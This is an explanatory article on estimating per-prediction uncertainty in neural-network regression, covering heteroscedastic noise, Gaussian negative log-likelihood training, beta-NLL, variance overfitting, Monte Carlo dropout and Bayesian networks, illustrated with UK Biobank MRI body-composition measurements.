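# Predicted variance and deep ensembles: estimating the error of each prediction, with applications to large medical imaging datasets

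## What an uncertainty estimate for a single prediction says

Uncertainty quantification is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates how wrong a result may be. In medical imaging, the question arises whenever a neural network produces a measurement that people used to make or check by hand. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values fitted to examples. Here it takes a scan and outputs a number. An uncertainty estimate is a second number, specific to that scan, that estimates how far the first is likely to be from the truth.

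Visceral fat, the fat around the abdominal organs, is a good example. Langner, Gustafsson and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Body Composition Analysis with Deep Regression Ensembles on UK Biobank MRI*, trained networks to estimate its volume in litres, along with five other measurements, from neck-to-knee magnetic resonance imaging (MRI). The scans came from UK Biobank, a British health study of more than half a million volunteers. The task is regression, which means predicting a number on a continuous scale instead of choosing a category. The networks predict the volume without outlining the fat, so a person who sees "3.4 litres" has no outline to check for mistakes, such as including part of the bowel.

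### Why the average error is not enough

On 1,096 test scans, the visceral fat predictions differed from the reference value (the measurement treated as correct, though it may contain errors) by 0.119 litres on average, or about 3.6%, which is a very good result. However, the networks badly overestimated visceral fat in one person with an atrophied right leg. They also badly overestimated the fat under the skin of this person's abdomen, predicting almost 20 litres when the reference value was about 15. The average error for that measurement was 0.192 litres, so this person's error was roughly 25 times the average. Spread over some 1,100 people, it adds less than 0.005 litres to the average, which is too little to notice.

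*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) notes that a patient wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case, and that its average reliability is a poor substitute. The difference matters in the clinic. *UQMIA*, a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026), notes that an uncertain prediction can prompt a second reading or another scan, while a confident wrong prediction gives nobody a reason to check it.

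### Noise that differs from scan to scan

Attaching an uncertainty to each prediction requires a way to describe errors. The variance is the average squared distance of a set of values from their mean. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, so for values measured in litres, it is also in litres. The mean and variance completely determine a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. About 68% of its values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, and about 95% lie within 1.96.

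A mean-variance network describes a range of plausible answers for a scan $x$ with two outputs, a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$. The lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) treat $\mu$ as the prediction and $\sigma$ as its uncertainty. The network learns the variance through a special training loss.

The variance is written as $\sigma^2(x)$ because it can differ from scan to scan. We can model the measured value as $y = g(x) + \varepsilon$, where $g$ is the true relation between scan and fat volume and $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean zero. The noise is homoscedastic if its variance is the same for every scan, and heteroscedastic if its variance depends on the scan. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, singled out heteroscedastic noise as especially important for images.

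For example, suppose nine scans in ten are easy, with errors that have a standard deviation of 0.10 litres, and one in ten is hard, with a standard deviation of 0.60 litres. The overall mean absolute error is 0.12 litres, almost the same as in the real test. Someone who assumed a single noise level would infer a standard deviation of 0.15 litres from that average and report "± 0.29 litres" with every result. That range is needlessly wide for the easy scans, where it contains the true value more than 99% of the time, and too narrow for the hard scans, where it does so only 38% of the time. A heteroscedastic model that had learned the difference would report ± 0.20 litres for the easy scans and ± 1.18 litres for the hard ones.

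The UK Biobank networks predicted steadily higher uncertainty as body size increased. Their errors were indeed larger for larger people, but Langner and colleagues found that the predicted uncertainty was higher than those errors justified. A network can therefore predict a different variance for each scan and still overestimate the error for some of them.

### Noise in the data and gaps in the model's knowledge

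Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data, and more training examples of the same kind would not remove it. For example, a patient's movement during a scan can blur away the edge between fat and bowel. Training on another ten thousand blurred scans would teach the network how large its errors on such scans tend to be, but it would not restore the missing edge.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more or better training data could reduce it. Here the typical case is a body type that is rare in the training set. The scan may be sharp and easy for a radiologist to measure, but the network has had too few examples to learn how images of such bodies relate to litres of fat.

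Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty may call for different remedies. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications*, a review of work on heart, brain and muscle recordings, De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) explain that when aleatoric uncertainty is high, an expert looking at the same recording should in theory do no better than the network, so the better option is a new recording or a different test. When epistemic uncertainty is high, the expert may well help. They caution that the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty itself comes from an imperfect model, so in practice the expert might still do better than the network.

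Image faults, too, can cause either aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty. De Jong and colleagues count a disconnected electrode as aleatoric, because it destroys the signal, and slow drift in the baseline as epistemic, because it only obscures a signal that a better model could learn to recover. By the same reasoning, motion blur in MRI would be mostly aleatoric. A water-fat swap, which exchanges the two signals in part of the image, would be closer to epistemic, because the information is still there under the wrong label.

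Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that some epistemic uncertainty remains no matter how much more data is collected from the same source. In the example used for the proof, all training data come from region 0, where the labels are coin flips. In region 1, a hidden bit determines the label, and data from region 0 contain no information about that bit. A million more examples from region 0 would leave the prediction for region 1 at fifty-fifty, but one example from region 1 is enough to determine the label there.

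People with knee implants are a region 1 for the body composition networks, because Langner and colleagues excluded them from their experiments. A larger training set with the same exclusion rule would still contain no direct information about them. Rarity has a similar but milder effect. If one person in 10,000 has a certain build, a random sample of 8,500 scans has a 43% chance of including nobody with that build.

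### The split depends on the inputs and the model

Aleatoric uncertainty is what remains unknown given the inputs used and, on some definitions, the kind of model, so it is not a fixed property of the patient or the disease.

Liver fat shows how uncertainty depends on the inputs. In the UK Biobank tests, its relative error was 21.6%, compared with less than 5% for the other measurements. Its reference values came from a dedicated liver scan, while the networks received only a simpler neck-to-knee scan that separates water from fat less faithfully. Langner and colleagues regard that simpler scan as an inherent limit on accuracy. For a network that receives only the simpler scan, the uncertainty from the missing detail is aleatoric. Giving the network the liver scan should remove much of that uncertainty, even though the liver itself hasn't changed. *JUCAL* (2026) states more generally that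 measuring additional features can lower uncertainty that looked irreducible.

*A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning* (2024) uses two overlapping classes of points to show how an extra input can increase epistemic uncertainty. Adding a second feature separates the classes, so aleatoric uncertainty falls, but the same number of points is spread over a larger space with more empty regions, so epistemic uncertainty rises. Preprocessing that discards data has the opposite effect. Langner and colleagues flattened each three-dimensional scan into a two-dimensional image containing 0.5% of the original data. This made learning easier but almost certainly removed useful information, and the variation it would have explained becomes noise for every network trained on the flattened images.

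Researchers agree less on how the choice of model affects this classification. In an example from *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a die roll is random for a model that ignores the die's motion but predictable in principle for one that tracks it. *Position* (2025), a paper on the field's conflicting definitions, shows that researchers disagree about the error that remains when a model is too simple to fit its data, however many examples it gets. Some call this error aleatoric because more data will not reduce it within that class of models, while others reject the label because a better model would reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count the uncertainty from a poor choice of model class as epistemic. A figure labelled "aleatoric" therefore means little unless the reader knows what inputs the network received and which definition its builders used.

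### Intervals, coverage and calibration

A predicted variance becomes useful to most readers once it is converted into a range, but people confuse two different kinds of range. A confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as a population average, while a prediction interval is a range for the value of one new case.

Suppose researchers measure 10,000 people and find a mean of 4 litres of visceral fat with a standard deviation of 2 litres. The 95% confidence interval for the population mean is 4 ± 0.04 litres. The 95% prediction interval for the next person, who has not yet been scanned, is about 4 ± 3.9 litres. Measuring a million people would shrink the confidence interval to about ± 0.004 litres but barely change the prediction interval, which reflects how much people differ.

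The same gap remains once there is a scan. Let $s^2(x)$ be the variance that comes from not knowing the correct mean for scans like $x$, and $\sigma^2(x)$ the noise of individual values around that mean. If the two are independent, then under the Gaussian assumption

$$\text{confidence interval: } \mu(x) \pm 1.96\, s(x), \qquad \text{prediction interval: } \mu(x) \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + s^2(x)}.$$

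The patient needs the prediction interval, which the literature often calls a confidence interval. For example, Langner and colleagues use "confidence intervals" for the intervals around individual measurements, and Valdenegro-Toro defines a confidence interval as a range that should contain the true value of the output at a stated rate.

Coverage is the share of cases whose true value falls inside the stated interval. Calibration is the agreement between stated and observed coverage. A model is overconfident if its intervals are too narrow.

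Both are again averages, so the original problem remains. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, where the 95% holds over the whole stream of patients, from conditional coverage, where it holds for every possible input $x$ separately. In the invented example, nine in ten scans are easy and one in ten is hard. If we report ± 0.40 litres for all of them, the interval contains the true value for 95% of scans overall. This is made up of practically all the easy scans but only half of the hard ones.

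### Error bar, ranking and alarm

Once a network produces an uncertainty for each scan, people put it to three different uses.

- **Error bar.** A researcher relating visceral fat to diabetes wants to know whether a value is good to 0.2 litres or to 1.2. The size of the number has to be right.
- **Ranking for human review.** A team with 30,000 scans and time to check 300 wants the worst errors near the top of the list. Only the order matters.
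- **Alarm for unfamiliar inputs.** An operator wants to know that a scan is unlike anything in the training data, whether or not the network happened to get it right.

An uncertainty estimate can work as an error bar but fail as a ranking, or the reverse, so it makes sense that Gheiji and colleagues teach the evaluation of these uses in separate sessions. Halving every one of a set of perfectly calibrated Gaussian uncertainties leaves the ranking of cases unchanged, but the "95%" intervals then cover only 67%. Conversely, giving every person the same estimate of 4 ± 3.9 litres, without using the scans, produces the right coverage but no ranking. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025), a study of pulse-signal models, describes this as being well calibrated but unsharp. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) likewise warns that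 a model can pass the usual interval check while predicting the true distribution very poorly. The same problem also occurs outside regression, in segmentation, where a network outlines structures in an image. *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control* (2026) cites several evaluations in which good calibration did not bring good error detection.

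Langner and colleagues ran their networks on 330 people whose images had visible faults, such as metal objects, odd positioning or water-fat swaps. Many of the predictions were still accurate, and uncertainty was high mostly where the error was large. The estimates were therefore well suited to error bars and review lists, but they failed as an alarm for abnormal images because many of those images received low uncertainty.

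Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, found the reverse pattern when they compared 18 methods on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The method that best distinguished corrupted photographs from clean ones measured how far an image's internal representation lay from those of the training images. On clean photographs, it could not distinguish the network's right answers from its wrong ones. Temperature scaling, which corrects all of a network's confidences with one fitted number, greatly improved calibration but did not improve the ranking of errors.

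These networks classified photographs, so the results do not show which method would win on MRI volumes. The winning alarm was also less general than its result suggested. Mucsányi and colleagues had trained it for the benchmark on the same kinds of corruption, at the same strength, as in the test. When they raised the strength by one step, its advantage vanished.

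## Training a network to predict its own variance

A collection of scans may come with reference values for fat volume, but the scans have no labels for noise level. A mean-variance network can learn the variance anyway, because its loss function scores the predicted value and variance together against the reference value. Nix and Weigend derived this loss for neural networks in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression* (1994), and it is still the standard one.

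### From likelihood to loss

The derivation assumes that the reference value $y$ for a scan $x$ comes from a Gaussian distribution with the network's predicted mean and variance. The density of that distribution at $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2(x)}} \exp\left(-\frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}\right).$$

Seen as a function of the network's outputs, this density is the likelihood. Good outputs give the observed values a high likelihood. If the cases are independent, the likelihood of the whole training set is the product of the individual ones. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into the search for a minimum:

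$$-\log p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2(x) + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last term is a constant, so we can drop it. The other two make up the Gaussian negative log-likelihood (NLL). A larger variance shrinks the error term but raises the log term, so the network cannot minimize the loss by predicting a very large variance everywhere.

Ordinary regression is the special case in which $\sigma^2$ is the same for every scan, so minimising the NLL over $\mu$ is the same as minimising the squared error. The best single variance is then the average squared error, as Stirn and Knowles (2020) note in *Variational Variance*.

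If a scan has a reference value of 5.0 litres and the network predicts 4.6 litres, the squared error is 0.16. The loss depends on the predicted variance as follows.

| Predicted $\sigma^2$ | Predicted $\sigma$ (litres) | Log term | Error term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | −1.61 | 2.00 | 0.39 |
| 0.16 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| 0.64 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 0.13 | −0.10 |

The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. It is also lopsided: a variance four times too small costs 0.81 more than the best one, while a variance four times too large costs only 0.32 more. (A negative loss is nothing unusual here, since a density can exceed 1.)

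### Why the network learns an average

The best variance for each training scan is its own squared error, but the network can't simply output that, because the error also depends on the reference value and the network's only input is the image. The network predicts nearly the same variance for scans it represents similarly.

For example, suppose the network barely distinguishes between five training scans, and its errors on them are 0.1, −0.2, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.0 litres. The average squared error is 0.06, so the average loss over the five is $\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + 0.06/(2\sigma^2)$. This loss is lowest at $\sigma^2 = 0.06, a standard deviation of about 0.24 litres. The network predicts this value for all five scans, including the one it measured perfectly. Nix and Weigend describe the squared error as an "invented" target. The variance output trains much like a second regression whose labels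 are the squared errors of the first.

One test used artificial data, where the true noise level was known at every point. The network was trained on 1,000 points and evaluated on 100,000 new ones. About 67.0% of the errors were smaller than the predicted standard deviation, compared with 68.3% for an exact Gaussian. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.55 with the size of the actual error, close to the 0.58 for the true noise level. Even the true noise level correlates imperfectly because it gives only the typical size of an error, and each individual error is partly random.

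The predicted variance also includes errors that don't come from noise in the data. In a second experiment, Nix and Weigend predicted the intensity of a laser whose only known noise was small, uniform rounding error. Even so, the predicted variance was higher where the network fitted the signal badly. The output of a variance head is therefore not entirely "aleatoric".

### Outputs, minimum variances, units and missing values

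Most mean-variance networks have a shared body that extracts features from the image, followed by two output layers, or heads, one for the mean and one for the variance. Nix and Weigend instead gave the variance its own hidden layer, connected directly to the input. In their experience, the results were worse when the variance was computed from features learned for predicting the mean.

A variance must be positive, but the raw output $r$ of a network can be any number. Kendall and Gal therefore treat the output as the logarithm of the variance, $s = \log\sigma^2$. The loss becomes $\frac{1}{2}e^{-s}(y-\mu)^2 + \frac{1}{2}s$, which avoids division by zero. A common alternative is the softplus function, $\log(1+e^r)$, which Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022) use in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*. A raw output of 10 gives a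 variance of about 22,000 through the exponential and about 10 through softplus. Softplus is therefore less likely to produce extremely large variances, but a log-variance output makes it easier to change the variance by orders of magnitude.

Setting a minimum variance is also sensible. Seitzer and colleagues add $10^{-8}$ to every predicted variance. *CAAL* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for choosing which air-pollution samples to measure, adds $10^{-6}$. These constants only prevent numerical errors. Nix and Weigend chose a more meaningful minimum of 0.25 for the laser data, because rounding made each reading uncertain by up to 0.5. Similarly, if repeated manual measurements of the same scan have a standard deviation of 0.05 litres, a predicted variance below 0.0025 is not credible.

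Standardising the targets means subtracting the training mean and dividing by the training standard deviation. This puts litres and percentages on the same scale and starts the variance output near a reasonable value. The outputs must then be converted back to the original units. If visceral fat has a standard deviation of 2 litres in the training set, a standardised variance of 0.0064 means a standardised $\sigma$ of 0.08, or 0.16 litres. Converting to litres also changes the NLL, here by $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so NLL values are comparable only when they are computed in the same units.

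A network with several measurements needs a mean and a variance for each, and the simplest loss adds up their NLLs. Often some people lack a reference value for one of the measurements. A mask lets the network learn from the values they do have. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the NLL for person $i$ and measurement $j$, and let $m_{ij}$ be 1 if the reference value exists and 0 if it does not. The loss is then

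$$L = \frac{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}\,\ell_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} m_{ij}}.$$

Filling missing entries with the population mean would be a mistake, because the network would train on false values and predict larger variances to account for the resulting errors. Each missing entry still needs a finite placeholder before the code multiplies it by the mask, because zero times "not a number" is "not a number".

### The version for classification and segmentation

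A classifier has no distance $y-\mu$ to divide by a variance. It outputs one raw score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. A segmentation network does this for every pixel. Kendall and Gal adapted the idea by having the network predict a standard deviation for the logits as well. During training, they add random noise of that size to the logits $T$ times, average the resulting probabilities, and take the negative logarithm for the true class $c$:

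$$\hat z_t = f(x) + \sigma(x)\,\varepsilon_t, \quad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad L = -\log\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{softmax}(\hat z_t)_c.$$

The image passes through the network only once, and only the cheap last step repeats.

For example, suppose a pixel could be either fat or bowel, and is really fat. The network's logit for bowel is 4 higher than its logit for fat. Without noise, the probability of fat is 0.018 and the loss is 4.02. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 4 to each logit raises the average probability of fat to about 0.25 and lowers the loss to about 1.39. If the pixel were really bowel, the same noise would raise the loss from 0.02 to 0.29. Noise of this size therefore lowers the average loss only if the network is wrong on more than about one in eleven such pixels. As in regression, the network needs no uncertainty labels to learn where it tends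 to be wrong.

The gains in accuracy were small. Kendall and Gal measured intersection over union, the overlap between the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. It rose from 67.1% to 67.4% on street scenes and from 36.5% to 37.1% on indoor scenes. An ordinary classifier can already represent uncertainty with logits that are closer together, which may be why predicting the variance added little.

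### How the variance changes the fit of the mean

In training, each output takes small steps against its gradient, which is the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For the NLL, the two gradients are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - (y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

The variance gradient is positive when the predicted variance is larger than the squared error and negative when it is smaller, so training moves the variance toward the squared error. The mean gradient is the ordinary error divided by the predicted variance, so scans with a larger predicted variance affect the fit less.

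Consider a clear scan with an error of 0.1 litres and a blurred one with an error of 1 litre, each with a predicted variance equal to its squared error. Under squared-error training, the gradients are proportional to 0.1 and 1, so the blurred scan has ten times as much influence on the network as the clear one. The NLL divides each error by its variance, which gives gradients of $0.1/0.01 = 10$ and $1/1 = 1$ and reduces the blurred scan's influence to a tenth of the clear scan's. Kendall and Gal call this learned loss attenuation. It can stop a few very noisy scans from worsening the fit to the others. On Nix and Weigend's artificial data, it lowered the squared error on new points from 0.593 to 0.570 of the total variance, compared with 0.563 for the true function.

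Attenuation works only if the noise can be predicted from the image. If a clerk swaps two people's reference values, their scans still look normal, so the predicted variance stays low and the false values have the same relative influence on training as under squared error. A different error distribution can help with such cases. In their depth experiments, Kendall and Gal used a Laplace distribution with scale $b$, whose loss, $|y-\mu|/b + \log b$ plus a constant, grows with the absolute error instead of its square. On outdoor photographs, predicting this scale for each pixel cut the relative error in estimated distance from 0.167 to 0.149, while the root mean squared error (RMSE), which large errors dominate, barely changed, from 3.92 to 3.93.

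Attenuation can also hinder learning, because the predicted variance is large wherever errors are large, whether the scan is blurred or the network hasn't learned to interpret it yet. Nix and Weigend warned that early in training, the network can treat patterns it has not learned as noise and then learn little more about them.

Kläser, Borges and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-channel uncertainty-aware multi-resolution network for MR to CT synthesis*, may have encountered a mild version of this. They trained networks to produce whole-body computed tomography (CT) images from MRI, with and without a predicted variance for each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The network that predicted variances had lower mean squared error but higher mean absolute error, and bones in its images looked blurrier and too faint. They attribute this to low confidence in bone, where all their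 networks made their largest errors. This is weak evidence, because they had scans from only 32 people and tested on five.

### When hard regions never recover

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrated this most clearly by training a small network on 1,000 points from a sine wave with an amplitude of 0.4 and almost no noise (a standard deviation of 0.01). The network reached the best possible fit in 100,000 updates with squared error, but with the NLL it had still not fitted much of the wave after ten million. They repeated the NLL run with other random starts and optimisers, and the RMSE never fell below 0.1, ten times the achievable value.

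The network first fitted a nearly straight line through the wave and raised its predicted variance to match the errors. Errors above and below the line cancelled out, so the gradient did little to bend it. The line eventually began to bend at the left end, where the predicted variance fell sharply as the fit improved, and those points came to dominate the gradient. The effect was like sampling the unfitted points about a hundred times less often than uniform sampling would. The NLL still has its minimum at the correct answer, but gradient descent gets stuck before reaching it.

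Their remedy, $\beta$-NLL, multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A stop-gradient operation makes the training software treat this factor as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing the factor. The mean gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial L_\beta}{\partial\mu} = \frac{\mu - y}{\sigma^{2-2\beta}}.$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is the ordinary NLL, and with $\beta = 1$ the mean trains exactly as under squared error. The sine wave shows what lies between. A flat line through it has a typical error of 0.28, while a good fit has a typical error of 0.01. If the predicted standard deviations match, the gradients are:

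| Loss | Unfitted region | Fitted region |
|---|---|---|
| NLL ($\beta = 0$) | 3.6 | 100 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | 1 | 1 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 0.28 | 0.01 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend starting with $\beta = 0.5$. In a simulation where a network predicts how an object slides when pushed, this setting cut the RMSE from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as squared-error training (0.0068), and also improved the likelihood. They found that the cases the NLL network had fitted badly were the most important ones, because they captured the physical interactions.

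The benefit was smaller elsewhere. Plain squared error was best or statistically tied for best in accuracy on all 12 tabular data sets, compared with seven for $\beta = 0.5$ and five for the ordinary NLL. For estimating depth from indoor photographs, $\beta = 0.5$ lowered the RMSE by less than 2% and made the likelihood worse. Losses based on Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails than a Gaussian, generally gave better likelihoods than $\beta$-NLL but less accurate means. The extra factor also makes the $\beta$-NLL value meaningless as a measure of quality, so the original NLL and the RMSE are the curves to monitor.

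### Separating the mean from the variance

Stirn and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, went further than $\beta$-NLL. They train the mean as if the loss were squared error, and they also stop the variance loss from changing the features that the mean and variance outputs share. The predicted mean is then provably as accurate as that of a network without a variance output.

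A drawback of the method of Stirn and colleagues is that the variance head can use only features learned for the mean. Immer, Palumbo and colleagues, in *Effective Bayesian Heteroscedastic Regression with Deep Neural Networks* (2023), tested the effect of this by training networks to predict the angle of a rotated handwritten digit. The noise in the angle depended on which digit it was, but the mean did not. A simple classifier using the network's last layer identified the digit correctly 51% of the time after training with the method of Stirn and colleagues, no better than after training without a variance output (52%). After training with $\beta$-NLL at 0.5, it was correct 72% of the time.

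A medical network could have the same problem. Features trained only to predict fat volume might not capture metal or motion in the scan, which may be of little use for predicting the volume but very useful for judging how reliable the measurement is.

Immer and colleagues had the network output $\mu/\sigma^2$ and $-1/(2\sigma^2)$, called the natural parameters of the Gaussian. The loss is jointly convex in these two outputs, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, but it is generally not convex in the weights of a deep network that produces them. They also replaced the usual search for a single regularisation strength, which controls how strongly training discourages large weights, with a method that sets the strength automatically for each layer.

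On the rotated digits, most of the improvement seems to have come from the automatic regularisation, which raised the average log-likelihood from −5.56 to −5.31 for the ordinary outputs and from −5.42 to −5.32 for the natural ones. On some small tabular data sets, though, the ordinary outputs remained unstable and the natural ones did much better. But in a test on noise-free data, *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) found the natural form less accurate than both the ordinary NLL and squared error.

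Several methods from 2026 separate the training of the mean and the variance in other ways. Jiang and colleagues train the mean with squared error and let the variance loss affect the shared features at a tenth of its normal weight. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) also uses stop-gradients, for data in which some target values are rare.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, train the mean and variance separately. They train an ordinary network to predict the mean, freeze it, and then use held-out data to fit small linear heads that predict the variance from its intermediate layers. The intermediate layers usually worked better than the last one, probably because the last layer keeps information about the variance in a form that a linear head cannot easily use. When estimating people's ages from photographs, all the methods compared had a mean error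 of about 4.9 years, but the separate heads had the lowest NLL, at 3.25, compared with 3.37 for ordinary NLL training and 3.32 for $\beta$-NLL. For one molecular property, the separate heads needed only 200 held-out examples to beat the networks that learned both outputs together.

Jordahn and colleagues also doubt that the NLL damages the mean as often as earlier work suggests. In their experiments, the older methods performed well if training continued until the mean had converged and the variances were then rescaled using held-out data. They suspect that other researchers stopped training when the validation NLL was best, which can be long before the mean converges.

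This could explain some of the results of Seitzer and colleagues, who chose several of their models by validation likelihood. It cannot explain the poor fit to the sine wave, which persisted after ten million updates. But that network was small and the noise was tiny compared with the signal, and Seitzer and colleagues found that larger networks tended to do better. The fault is real, but it may never appear in a large image network trained on moderately noisy reference values. Training a second copy with squared error is an easy way to check.

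### When training errors are too small

Overfitting is a more common problem for large networks. A network learns to predict variance from its errors on the training set, which are usually smaller than its errors on new scans. If the typical error is 0.10 litres in training and 0.15 litres on new scans, the predicted standard deviations will be about a third too small, and intervals meant to cover 95% of new cases will cover about 81%.

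A network large enough to memorise its training set can drive its predicted variances towards zero. As the errors approach zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance becomes $1/(2\sigma^2)$, which is always positive and grows as the variance shrinks, so training keeps reducing the variance until it reaches the minimum allowed. Jordahn and colleagues found that networks trained this way often predicted variances close to zero for every case, but usually still ranked the cases sensibly. Multiplying the variances by a single factor fitted on held-out data was enough to make them useful.

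Nix and Weigend saw a milder case with their laser data. On the training points, 94.9% of errors were within two predicted standard deviations, almost exactly the share expected from a Gaussian. On new points, only 88.0% were.

They had already proposed a partial remedy, which Jordahn and colleagues later adapted. They split the data into two halves, trained the mean on one half, and then trained the variance on the other, where the errors were not artificially small because the mean had not been fitted to that data. A third phase trained everything together on a fresh split. Training the mean first also lets the network learn hard patterns before a high predicted variance can reduce their influence on training. Stronger regularisation is another option, but *Cooperative Bayesian and variance networks disentangle aleatoric and epistemic uncertainties* (2025) criticises the usual methods as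 ad hoc and instead trains a variance network together with a Bayesian one, which represents its weights as probability distributions.

Overfitting makes it harder to decide when to stop training. The validation NLL can start to rise because the variances are shrinking too far, even while the predicted mean is still improving. Stopping at the lowest NLL gives better variances but possibly a worse mean. Jordahn and colleagues stop when the mean is best and correct the variances afterwards. This makes sense if held-out data are available, because a scaling factor can correct variances of the wrong size but not a poor mean.

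### Finding the fault in curves and residuals

A residual is the difference between the reference value and the prediction, $y-\mu$. Dividing it by the predicted standard deviation gives a standardised residual, $(y-\mu)/\sigma$. If the predicted variances are the right size, the standardised residuals have a standard deviation of about 1. The standardised residuals and the training curves together help to distinguish the faults.

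| Fault | Training curves | Residuals |
|---|---|---|
| The network never fits the hard cases | RMSE levels off above that of a copy trained with squared error | A long tail or second peak of large errors, with large predicted variances |
| The variances reflect training errors | Validation NLL rises while validation RMSE stays flat or falls | Standardised residuals have a spread near 1 in training but well above 1 in validation |
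| The variances collapse | Training NLL keeps falling, sometimes with sudden spikes | Many predicted variances sit at the minimum |
| The variance head lacks the right features | RMSE is good, but NLL is hardly better than with one constant variance | Some groups have much larger errors than others but similar predicted variances |

Poorly fitted hard cases are the easiest to overlook because their predicted variances match their errors, so the standardised residuals look fine. Seitzer and colleagues point out that the RMSE curve may also look flat while the network is still improving on cases it already fits well, because those improvements are too small to show in the average. They recommend plotting a histogram of the errors on a logarithmic scale, where the easy and hard cases appear as separate groups. Someone can then look at the scans with the largest errors and judge whether they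 are truly noisy or whether the network should have been able to measure them.

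## How repeated sampling differs from a predicted variance

A mean-variance network learns its uncertainty from its errors on the training set and outputs it in a single pass. The main alternative, which needs no variance output, runs a network many times on the same scan with a random change each time and uses the spread of the answers as the uncertainty. Some versions change the network's units, while others change its weights or the image, and the meaning of the spread depends on which they change.

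### Switching off units

Dropout began as a way to reduce overfitting. At each training step, it sets the outputs of randomly chosen units to zero, so the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout is normally turned off after training, so the network gives the same output every time it is run on the same input. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, run the network $T$ times on each input, then use the average of the outputs as the prediction and their variance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.

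The justification for repeated sampling comes from Bayesian statistics, which describes unknown quantities with probability distributions. For a neural network, the unknowns are the weights, and their distribution given the training data is called the posterior. Gal and Ghahramani showed that dropout training can be interpreted as fitting an approximate posterior. Each pass drops its own set of units and so acts as a draw of one plausible network. If plausible networks disagree about a scan, the training data do not determine the answer for that scan.

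Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on carbon dioxide measurements from Mauna Loa in Hawaii and asked for predictions far beyond the data. An ordinary network gave an absurd value and no indication that it was unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout also gave an absurd average, but its predictions varied widely from pass to pass. But the amount of variation depended on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function, Gal and Ghahramani drew bands of eight standard deviations instead of two to make the spread visible.

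The method works with any network that already uses dropout, and the passes can run in parallel. Running more passes gives a more precise estimate of the spread but doesn't make the spread smaller. If the answers are roughly Gaussian, the relative error of the estimated standard deviation after $T$ passes is about $1/\sqrt{2(T-1)}$, which is 32% for six passes, 10% for 50 and 5% for 200.

### Drawing the weights from a distribution

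A Bayesian neural network represents the posterior more directly. Each weight becomes a distribution with its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters, as Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2022) explain in *Trustworthy clinical AI solutions*, a review of 130 medical imaging papers. Each pass draws a new value for every weight. As with dropout, the spread of the predictions reflects how much they depend on parameters that the data leave uncertain.

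Training has to fit the whole distribution $q(\theta)$ over the weights $\theta$. The usual loss for one network adds two terms:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{q(\theta)}\Big[-\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big).$$

The expectation pushes $q$ toward weights that fit the data. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far $q$ is from the prior $p(\theta)$, the distribution assumed before training, and so penalizes needlessly precise weights. Because the expectation grows with the number of cases and the KL term does not, a larger training set should make the weights more certain. Lambert and colleagues warn that these networks need extensive changes to the architecture and much more computation to train and run.

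### Changing the image

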